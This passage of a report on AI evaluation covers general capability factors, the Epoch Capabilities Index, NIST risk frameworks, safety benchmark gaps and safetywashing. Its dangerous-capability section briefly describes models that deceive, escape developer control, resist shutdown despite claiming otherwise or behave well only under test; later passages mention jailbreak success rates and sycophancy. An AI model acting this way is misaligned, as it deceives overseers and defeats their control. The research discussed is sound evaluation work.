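The last two results are not independent, because both studies took their scores from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis. Zhu's 96 rows also include some models more than once, at different settings for how long they reason. But the pattern holds in other data. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance in a dataset of models' responses, although as many as three factors passed parallel analysis.

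Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If maths and coding were separate abilities, the correlation between categories should be much lower. But some pairs had as few as five models in common, so individual correlations are unreliable.

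### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers can also put models on a single scale with the item response formula, in which a model's chance of answering an item correctly depends on the gap between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. The steepness of the formula's curve, called discrimination, determines how sharply an item separates models just below its difficulty from those just above. A three-parameter version, which the Iowa Reading Research Center (2020) describes for school tests, adds a parameter for guessing, since a model that picks at random among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

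Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same formula to whole benchmarks:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination. Ho and colleagues estimated the capability of GPT-5 at 2.65 and that of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, at 1.77. The two models' predicted scores on three invented benchmarks show how D and α affect scores.

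| Benchmark | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 2, discrimination 3 | 88% | 33% |
| Difficulty 2, discrimination 1 | 66% | 44% |
| Difficulty 0, discrimination 3 | nearly 100% | over 99% |

The last benchmark is too easy to distinguish the two models. Difficulty affects real scores in a similar way. Epoch AI reports that one version of GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a practice version of a US school maths contest, but only 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark. Much of that gap comes from the difficulty of the questions, so the two percentages alone don't show that the model's ability is uneven.

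Researchers can use the formula to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If model X took benchmarks 1 and 2, model Y took 2 and 3, and model Z took 3 and 4, they can compare X and Z through Y, which shares a benchmark with each. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They fit the formula by searching for the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so they have to choose a zero point and, for a similar reason, the size of a unit.

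This method produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI scales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and in principle a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

The single capability number predicts scores well, explaining an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Ho and colleagues also compared it with time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. It explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the median for individual benchmarks was 62%. A few benchmarks explained more, but each had results for at most 13 models.

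The choice of benchmarks also seems to matter little for the overall ranking. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the Epoch index and an index built from different benchmarks, across 118 model versions. This agreement is expected if both indices measure the same thing, but it could also arise because newer models beat older ones on almost any set of benchmarks.

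### One real ability, or many that improve together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which a single dimension would explain so much about models' scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities, so developers work on all of them.

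Benchmark scores look roughly the same whether a model has a general ability or many separate narrow skills. AI has produced both kinds of system. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

Which world we are in affects how to predict performance on a task that has no benchmark. In the deep world, a model with a high general score should do well on a new task, while in the contingent world it should do well only if its developer trained it for something similar. Developers in the contingent world would also have to pay for each improvement separately, so broad progress would depend on continued investment. Krakauer draws a related distinction from psychology, between a general factor that causes test scores and one that only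 summarizes them.

Epoch AI's evidence comes from the second principal component of its data. The first component explained about half the variance and gave every benchmark shown a positive weight. The second was barely distinguishable from chance. It gave positive weights to benchmarks of agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to some benchmarks of vision and advanced maths. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

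These models were from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may have quite different profiles. Epoch AI argues that Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a side effect. If one ability governed both, the models should have excelled at maths too. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their single-number formula. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

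Epoch AI calls this only a bit of evidence for the contingent world. It sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, which would make less sense if skills transferred freely. But this isn't conclusive either, because specialised training might improve other skills too. A better test would be a benchmark of something truly unusual that no developer has trained for. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would favour the deep world. Outsiders would find it difficult to confirm that a benchmark qualifies, because they don't know what was in the training data.

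### How release dates and model size inflate the general factor

A table of scores that mixes old and new models will show a strong general factor almost regardless of what the benchmarks measure. Epoch AI gives the example of time horizons, where its data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart rank in the same order on nearly any test. Fiction.liveBench, a reading benchmark, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

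Release date alone could produce a large general factor, even if each benchmark measured a completely separate ability. In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each of five benchmarks. Suppose it accounted for 72% on all five, and the benchmarks had nothing else in common. Every pair would then correlate at 0.72, and the general factor (the first component) would explain (1 + 4 × 0.72)/5, or 78%, of the variance.

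The real first component explained 90% of the variance in the scores of 19 models. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%, and all the correlations remained positive. The trend over time therefore explains part of the general factor, but not all of it. In Zhu's larger dataset, a similar adjustment cut the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. That estimate is imprecise, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5.

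Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in one public leaderboard was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Zhu reports that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. In Kearns's statistical model, size helps produce several capabilities, which produce the scores, with some measurement error. The model removes the dominant factor and predicts scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an approach based on principal components.

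Neither adjustment rules out a real general factor. Larger models may really be better at nearly everything, and Ruan and colleagues found that within families of similar models the first component rises steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Zhu makes the same point about release dates, since newer models bring real improvements in data and methods, and subtracting the trend removes those too. Whether to adjust therefore depends on the decision. Someone studying progress since 2023 would leave the trend in. The trend doesn't help a company choose between models released in the same month, and the general factor will be less useful for that choice than the published percentages suggest.

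### How the choice of benchmarks matters

A high percentage can also hide a benchmark that is unrelated to the others. If nine benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.8 and a tenth correlates with none of them, the first component still explains 74% of the variance. A summary reporting only this figure would look much like the studies in the table above. Readers would need the loadings to spot the unrelated benchmark, whose loading on the first component is zero.

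Haznitrama and colleagues came close to finding such a benchmark. They gave models a visual version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of working out which pattern completes a grid. Scores on it had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. Scores on their full set of tests, most of them different from Raven's, had a correlation of 0.86 with that average. These figures are rough because the study used only ten models, but they suggest that the usual general factor barely reflects some abilities because the usual benchmarks rarely test them.

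Near-duplicate benchmarks push the share in the other direction. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on their index without adding any information. They also say that their benchmarks probably lean towards areas such as maths and reasoning. A general factor drawn from scores that lean this way is partly a maths and reasoning factor, and it will predict performance best on that kind of work.

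These studies mostly omit qualities other than capability. Ho and colleagues note that their index excludes speed and price. In Ren and colleagues' comparison of 27 models, honesty under pressure fell as computing power rose, so it might load negatively on the general factor, or not at all. The studies therefore support the claim that a few factors explain most *capability* scores, but separate evidence is needed to determine whether the same is true of safety benchmarks.

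### Signs of more than one dimension

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. On four benchmarks of knowledge, maths and programming, the first component's share changed as follows.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

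According to Krakauer, developers at first all made their models larger, and later turned to different methods, such as long written reasoning and tool use. On a second set of five benchmarks, the figure fell from 92% to 77% between the first two periods. Each period is short, so release dates are unlikely to explain the decline.

The samples are too small to be strong evidence, though. Four models are too few for parallel analysis of four benchmarks, as Krakauer acknowledges, and even with seven models, a correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.96. Saturation may also have lowered the correlations. As models approach full marks on an old benchmark, the differences between them shrink until they mostly reflect chance and marking errors, and correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before. In every period that Krakauer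 could test, only one factor passed parallel analysis.

Krakauer also removes the first component and examines what is left. Seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, averaging −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign that strength in one area comes at the expense of another. Most of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. When the weights are nearly equal, as they are here, removing the first component amounts to subtracting each model's average, so its remaining scores must add up to about zero. For five benchmarks, that forces an average correlation of around −1/4. The same happens in the invented table, where model 2's strength in maths becomes a relative weakness in coding and knowledge. The pairs that still correlate positively are more informative. They include competition maths and graduate-level science, at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming,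 at 0.53.

Zhu tests for further dimensions by hiding one benchmark, predicting its scores from the other eleven, and checking whether several factors predict better than a plain average. For four benchmarks of paid or practical work, such as banking tasks, the average explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%. The gain was statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, but it disappeared with methods based on decision trees. Parallel analysis had kept only one factor in the same data, so an extra dimension can be too weak to pass that test and still improve predictions slightly.

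A four-axis version of the Epoch index, from August 2026, places people and models on the same scales. A single axis cannot do this well, because most people find certain visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions very hard, while many models are the opposite. The axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. The four axes predicted left-out scores much better than one axis did, though part of that advantage may come from including people.

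Only 6% of the table was filled, with about six scores for each model or group of people. Repeated runs of the analysis settled on different axes until two assumptions were added: that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The second assumption is close to what separates the deep and contingent worlds, since it implies that a new release will probably improve in every area at once. Testing the same recent models on many more of the same benchmarks would provide better evidence about the number of dimensions than adding further assumptions.

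## The view that risks and uses should decide what is measured

Statistical methods pick out the qualities on which models differ most, but a quality can matter a great deal even if models barely differ on it. Suppose every model on the market gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations about medicines. They would all score the same on a benchmark of such advice, so the scores would have no variance and no factor could reflect them. A hospital would still want to know about the 2%. People who hold the third view would start with what could go wrong in the hospital and choose dimensions from there.

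Risk also affects how to read a score. On a list of capabilities, knowing more chemistry counts as an improvement. But Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, though it knows far more, because it could help with weapon design and GPT-2 could not. The intended use matters too. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) observe in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that false statements may do more damage in an app that delivers news than in one that helps with creative writing. The same factuality test can serve for both apps, but an error rate that is acceptable in one may be too high in the other.

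### Starting from risks: the NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary and covers AI systems of every kind. It does contain a list of dimensions. According to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), one of its chapters, a trustworthy system has seven characteristics:

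- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, with harmful bias under control

The other dimensions depend on validity and reliability. Accountability and transparency also depend partly on the organisation that runs the system, so testing a model's answers is not enough to measure them.

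NIST uses this list differently from the way most broad lists are used. It does not expect every organisation to give all seven characteristics equal attention, because they rarely all apply and their importance varies with the setting. It also says that trade-offs between them are usual. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are scarce, and a system that people can interpret easily may predict less well. Measurement can show that such a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not which side to favour. In NIST's view, that choice depends on the values at stake and needs an open justification.

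NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Once an organisation has set its policies and responsibilities, it usually starts with mapping. It records what the system is for, who will use it, how much risk is tolerable, and how likely and how large each possible impact is. Then, under a provision called Measure 1.1, it selects ways to measure the risks it has mapped, "starting with the most significant AI risks", and documents any risk or characteristic that it will not or cannot measure.

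Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patients' notes. Its staff might identify three risks: the summary omits an allergy, it reveals private information to the wrong person, or it is worse for patients whose notes contain a lot of dialect. If an omitted allergy is fairly likely and could kill someone, they should test for omissions first, using notes like the hospital's own, since NIST wants tests to resemble the conditions of use. They might never measure competition maths, however strongly it reflects the general factor. If they have no good test for privacy leaks, they should record that, because a manager who sees only good results may otherwise assume that the system protects privacy.

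Measure 1.1 does not specify how to rank a likely but minor harm against a rare but severe one, although there are ways to calculate a ranking. NIST does give the most urgent priority to risks of serious injury or death.

In August 2026 NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a method for building tests to suit a particular organisation. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The method has four stages and starts from the organisation's objectives. It leads to an assessment made up of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the method as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. In December NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its AI Risk Management Framework, called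 the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.

Bank supervision follows a similar order. A US bank regulator's framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026) begins with the purpose and permitted use of a bank's AI system. Risk classification comes second, and testing is the thirteenth of 16 components.

### Dangerous capabilities and the thresholds attached to them

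Intended use is a poor guide to some risks. A company might offer a model only as a homework helper, but if the model can find weaknesses in software, a user may get it to help with a cyberattack. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that a model with dangerous capabilities can pose risks even in a setting that seems safe. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

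Working back from such harms, they proposed two kinds of evaluation. One tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and the other tests its propensity to use them harmfully, which they call alignment. They list nine dangerous capabilities:

- attacking computer systems
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- long-term planning
- developing AI
- situational awareness, such as knowing whether a test is under way
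- self-proliferation, which includes escaping from the developer's control and running copies of itself

Shevlane and colleagues leave out generally useful skills such as understanding text, even though an attacker would need them too.

Their rule of thumb puts capability first. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. The developer then needs strong controls against misuse and strong evidence of alignment before releasing it. The assumption is pessimistic because evidence of alignment is hard to get. A model may write that it does not object to being shut down but act differently when it has a real opportunity to prevent a shutdown. A model with situational awareness might also behave well only during tests.

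Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have since adopted safety frameworks that use capability thresholds, so a model's score on one dimension can determine what its developer must do. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into practice computer networks and sets the threshold at half of them. If a new model breaks into 30% of the networks, up from 10%, the developer's obligations stay the same. If the next one breaks into 55%, the developer must restrict access to it and guard it more closely against theft, however well it scores on helpfulness or factuality.

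Shevlane and colleagues describe several possible responses to a worrying result, including pausing training, training a smaller model and limiting the release. They recommend tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that developers can see when a model is approaching a threshold. Thresholds also let competing developers warn each other that a model has passed a certain level without sharing detailed scores, because sharing those scores could encourage a race.

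A threshold is useful only to the extent that testing reveals what the model can do. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some tasks when prompted to reason step by step. If the model that broke into 30% of the practice networks could break into 60% with better prompting, the developer would wrongly conclude that it was below the threshold. Setting the threshold below the level that would be dangerous gives some protection against this error.

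Once a model crosses a threshold, the strength of its safeguards becomes the crucial dimension to measure next. Below the threshold, a model with weak safeguards may do little harm because it can give little dangerous help. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports how often an attacker gets past a model's safeguards in a single attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, the rate in November 2026 was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures do not measure how useful the resulting answers would be to someone making a weapon, so they need to be read alongside a capability test.

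### From a model's answers to effects on people

Context matters much more for many other harms. Weidinger and colleagues argue that context determines whether a capability causes harm, and they divide safety evaluation into three layers that take in progressively more context. Their example is misinformation.

| Layer | What an evaluator would study | Typical methods | Who is best placed to do it |
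|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether the system makes false statements | Fixed tests, deliberate attacks | The model's developer |
| Human interaction | Whether people believe them | Experiments, research with users | The company that builds the app |
| Systemic impact | Whether trust in shared sources of information declines | Pilot studies, impact assessments, forecasts | Governments and other outside bodies |

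"Capability" is broader here than in the rest of the literature. This layer covers any test of the system in isolation, including tests of propensities such as a tendency to repeat stereotypes.

Two systems with the same rate of false statements can mislead very different numbers of people if, for example, only one clearly labels AI-generated content. Weidinger and colleagues cite experiments in which people believed false information more readily in a video than in text. An accuracy score would not measure the effects of labeling or format. The layers need not be studied in sequence, since economists, for example, can study the effects of comparable technologies before a new model exists.

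When Weidinger and colleagues collected the available evaluations in October 2023, most were in the capability layer, and three quarters tested only text. Even well-studied harms were not fully covered. There were 83 evaluations of how systems represent different groups, but several of those on discrimination looked only at binary gender or skin colour. Researchers still use the three layers, as in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement between the people who label training data.

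Shevlane and colleagues excluded risks that depend mainly on social and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. The two approaches therefore suit different harms. An evaluator worried about weapons should test the model's capabilities whatever its intended use. An evaluator worried about misinformation needs to know who will read the answers and how they will be displayed.

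### Deciding which harms come first

A risk taxonomy classifies possible harms, and evaluators can use it as a list of things to test. On 1 December 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis published one for businesses, the Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy, in partnership with NVIDIA and Microsoft. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes five areas, and its new Safety Index so far covers only parts of two.

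| Risk area | Examples | First tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Hacking, malicious use of tools | Hacking |
| Data protection | Disclosure of personal or training data, theft of the model | None |
| Content | Self-harm, child safety, weapons and explosives, sexual images made without consent | All of these except sexual images |
| Human–AI interaction | Deception, manipulative design, sycophancy | None |
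| Bias | Profiling, marginalisation | None |

The company started with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Its industry partners had named these as their greatest concerns, and it hoped to set a baseline for others to build on. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response to them is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends so much on context.

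This choice makes scoring simpler, because there is little dispute that a model should refuse a request with no legitimate purpose. But the harms that people agree about are not always the ones that matter most to a particular user. A bank that uses a model to assess loan applications will face possible bias every day and may never receive a request about explosives. Under Measure 1.1, it should probably measure bias first. Artificial Analysis plans to extend its tests to the missing areas, but until then the bank will have to use other tests.

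Harms that depend on judgement can be measured. Gray Swan already tests for sycophancy and for "dark patterns", the manipulative design in the table above. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on sycophancy and 30.7% on dark patterns. Gray Swan uses five areas similar to the taxonomy's for general risks, and adds four catastrophic ones: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The similarity is weak evidence that these are the right areas, because Gray Swan was one of the organisations that supported the taxonomy.

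### What existing safety benchmarks leave out

If evaluators started from risks, their benchmarks should cover a wide range of them and distinguish serious failures from trivial ones. Yu and colleagues examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that most do neither. They sorted the benchmarks by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it.

| Kind of risk | Meaning | Example of what a benchmark tests | Benchmarks |
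|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Familiar risks with established tests | Bias, using fixed templates | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Risks that people expect but do not fully understand | New ways past a model's safeguards | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems documented in research but neglected in safety testing | Failure on data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Risks that nobody has foreseen | Unexpected behaviour when many models interact | 2 |

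The first row makes up 81% of the total. This imbalance is partly inherent to benchmarks, since designers can only write a fixed test for something they have in mind. The near-absence of the third kind is harder to excuse, because researchers already know about those problems and how to test for some of them.

Most benchmarks also don't measure how bad a failure is. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result is a proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as a standard or earlier research. 143 benchmarks (68%) use single exchanges, although real conversations often last much longer and a user can gradually lead a model towards a harmful answer.

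Only 72 benchmarks (34%) state which risks they leave out. Omitting this information is a basic failing by the standard of Measure 1.1, and one of the easiest to correct. The counts depend on the reviewers' classification, so Yu and colleagues treat them as indicating a trend, but small errors would not change the overall pattern.

They also built a small benchmark, about American teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health, to show how to start from a risk and a group of users. They took the frequency of each problem from national survey data and its severity from a four-level clinical scale, whose levels experts converted to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. A language model then rated the chatbots' replies on five skills of a good therapist, and its ratings matched an expert's exactly on 77% of 30 sampled items.

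Even after an evaluator has chosen a risk and a group of users, the right measure depends on the decision it will inform. In conversations about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short of a "good" reply 12.5% of the time. The estimated total potential harm was about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol because the calculation assumes that ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%, though the estimated harm per conversation was about 30% lower. A health official trying to reduce total harm would look at ChatGPT first, but a parent choosing between the two would care about harm per conversation.

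### Unforeseen risks, comparability and severity

Evaluators who measure only the risks they have thought of will miss others. Weidinger and colleagues accept this and note that the problem is worse for general-purpose systems, whose uses nobody has fully defined. They suggest imagining, step by step, how people might use a system, starting with the most dangerous uses. After release, developers should monitor what happens, keep records of incidents and be ready to withdraw the system.

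Yu and colleagues recommend more open-ended searches, such as having language models write new tests or letting many models interact. Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to get past models' safeguards, and these have produced 8.5 million conversations since September 2024. Such competitions are good at finding new ways to cause harms the organisers have already named, but they are less likely to reveal kinds of harm that nobody has named, so monitoring after release remains necessary. A general list of dimensions has the same weakness, as HELM's omission of software tools showed, but broad capability tests can at least show that a model has gained a new ability.

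Tailored tests also make results hard to compare. If two hospitals build their own tests, a score of 80 on one can't be compared with a score of 80 on the other. Weidinger and colleagues complain that developers' safety evaluations already differ too much to compare easily. They propose running general tests early and publishing the results, so that each user can decide what level is acceptable for a particular purpose. Gray Swan's tests of chemical and biological safeguards, which cover 54 models, show that this is practical for risks that many people share. General tests don't work for a risk specific to one hospital, but a hospital choosing between three models only needs to run its own test on those three.

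Judging severity is a more fundamental difficulty, because people disagree about how bad a given answer is, and their judgments differ by social group. In one study that Yu and colleagues describe, men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did. A majority vote among raters would hide the views of smaller groups, who may be the most exposed to the harm. Scores can also look more precise than they are, since halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users.

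A pass rate that ignores severity still makes a judgement about it, because counting every failure once treats an insult as equal to instructions for a bomb. Evaluators can make better judgements by borrowing severity scales from fields with more experience, such as the Abbreviated Injury Scale in medicine or the Common Vulnerability Scoring System in computer security. Weidinger and colleagues want acceptable levels of harm to be decided through legitimate processes, such as expert groups or democratic institutions, with a voice for the people affected. Most evaluators lack the time or authority to organise that, but they can still publish the severity they assigned to each kind of failure along with the separate results, so that a reader who disagrees can recalculate the total.

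## Whether safety scores measure more than capability

A safety score can rise because a model behaves better, or only because it is more capable. Suppose a benchmark tests whether a model can identify which of two actions most people would consider wrong. Some models fail because they misunderstand the question, so a developer that trains a larger model will probably see the score rise without working on the model's values. If the developer then advertises the higher score as progress on safety, customers may believe the model has become less dangerous when it has only become better at understanding the questions.

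*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposed that safety researchers show that their work improves safety more than general progress would have. Ren, Basart and colleagues made a similar idea measurable in *Safetywashing* (2024). They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, and they tried to find which benchmarks make this easy.

### Correlating safety benchmarks with capability

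Ren and colleagues first gave each model a general capability score. They took 12 benchmarks, including school maths, medical exam questions and common sense, and used each model's position on their first principal component as its score. They did this separately for 26 chat models, which are fine-tuned for conversation, and 27 base models, which have had only their initial training. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The researchers then reversed the safety benchmarks' scores where necessary, so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated each benchmark's rank correlation with the capability score, which is called its capabilities correlation.

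The first component explained 70.8% of the variance among the chat models. That is almost exactly what the average correlation between the 12 benchmarks, 0.675, would lead one to expect. The formula for k equally correlated benchmarks gives

(1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12 = 70.2%.

The real figure is slightly higher because the correlations vary, and the component gives more weight to the benchmarks that correlate most strongly with the others. So the 70% is another measure of the average correlation and adds no further evidence of a single general ability.

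Ren and colleagues judge how high the correlations between safety benchmarks and the capability score are by comparing them with two others: the 0.675 between capability benchmarks, and the 0.815 between the maths sections of two American college entrance tests, the SAT and the ACT. A stricter comparison is with the correlation between a capability benchmark and the capability score. When that score, the first component, explains 70.8% of the variance, the correlation is typically about √0.708, or 0.84. Several safety benchmarks correlate with the capability score almost this strongly.

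| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a popular mistake | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer in a conversation | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on a stereotype when the answer is unknown | −0.37 | −0.18 |
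| MACHIAVELLI | Doing little harm in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that the user prefers | −0.67 | −0.67 |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were highly correlated with capability. TruthfulQA scores correlated with general capability nearly as strongly as scores on the capability benchmarks did. More capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic, so a developer could not have improved its sycophancy score just by making its model larger.

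The table fits the distinction between capability and propensity. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people think is wrong, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test look at what it does. Ren and colleagues mention this pattern but warn against relying on it without measuring, because plausible arguments about what a benchmark measures often turned out wrong. For example, AdvGLUE, which adds typing errors and misleading paraphrases to ordinary language tasks, correlated with capability at 0.66, and the same tasks without these attacks correlated at 0.62, although one might expect a deliberate attack to test something other than general ability. Three tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43.

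Two halves of one benchmark can also measure different things. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous because they leave out a fact. The other half supply that fact, so they test reading comprehension, and scores on them had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. The BBQ paper presents the second half as a comparison for the first, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind has reported its score on the second half as a safety result.

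### Why the Brier score tracks accuracy

In one case, the correlation comes from the formula for the safety score. Researchers often measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, with the Brier score and sometimes with the root mean square (RMS) calibration error. Ren and colleagues found that chat models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, had a correlation of 0.955 with their Brier scores but only 0.201 with their RMS calibration errors. Among image classifiers, the figures were 0.985 and 0.152.

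In the simplest version, a model gives an answer with confidence c, and the answer is right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², so lower is better. Now take all the answers given with the same confidence c, and let a be the share of them that are right. Each right answer contributes (c − 1)² and each wrong one contributes c², so their average is

a(c − 1)² + (1 − a)c² = c² − 2ac + a = (c − a)² + a(1 − a).

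The first term, (c − a)², is the calibration term, which is zero when confidence matches accuracy. The second, a(1 − a), is the refinement term and does not contain the model's confidence. Averaging the sum of the two terms over every level of confidence gives the Brier score, whereas the RMS calibration error is the square root of the averaged calibration term alone.

Two invented models show the consequence.

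| | Confidence | Share right | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Model D | 99% | 90% | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.098 | 0.09 |

Model C is perfectly calibrated and model D is overconfident, but D has a much better Brier score because it is right more often. The score's refinement term can reach 0.25, while a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy adds only 0.01. So unless models are very badly calibrated, their Brier scores will differ mainly because their accuracy differs.

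The Brier score is useful for testing a calibration method on a single model, since the model's accuracy then barely changes. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will limit a metric to this use once it becomes popular, because anyone can improve the score by using a more capable model. They prefer metrics designed to exclude capability. HELM's calibration error does this because it has no refinement term.

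The MASK benchmark, by some of the same researchers, applies the same principle to honesty by comparing a model's statements with its own beliefs instead of with the facts. Ren and colleagues found that highly capable models tended to have accurate beliefs on more than 70% of the benchmark's questions, but no model in their main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases.

### How the choice of models changes the result

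A capabilities correlation can change with the set of models used to calculate it. A reader called shash42 raised this objection in response to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study on the forum LessWrong. More capable models usually came out later, when developers knew more about safety training, so capability may not have caused their higher safety scores. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing more models that had undergone safety training. adamk agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the models, but defended them as a starting point for finding the problems that larger models will not solve.

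TruthfulQA illustrates the objection. In early tests, larger models scored worse because they had learned more common misconceptions, but the trend later reversed. A researcher who calculated the correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability before the reversal might have concluded that the benchmark was not vulnerable to safetywashing.

The range of models matters too. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 400 requests for advice from people with few options, such as a student who cannot attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. A judge gave the advice two scores from 1 to 5, one for whether the person could act on it and one for how safe it would be to follow. The paper concludes that safety does not follow capability, by which it means the first score. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whether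 people could act on its advice, but 0.09 lower on safety.

Across all 15 models, however, the published scores for safety and practical advice have a rank correlation of about 0.87. Among the eight models with the most practical advice, the correlation is only about 0.16. The weakest models did badly on both, which produces most of the overall correlation. Eight models are too few for a precise figure, but the leading model with the most practical advice may not be the safest.

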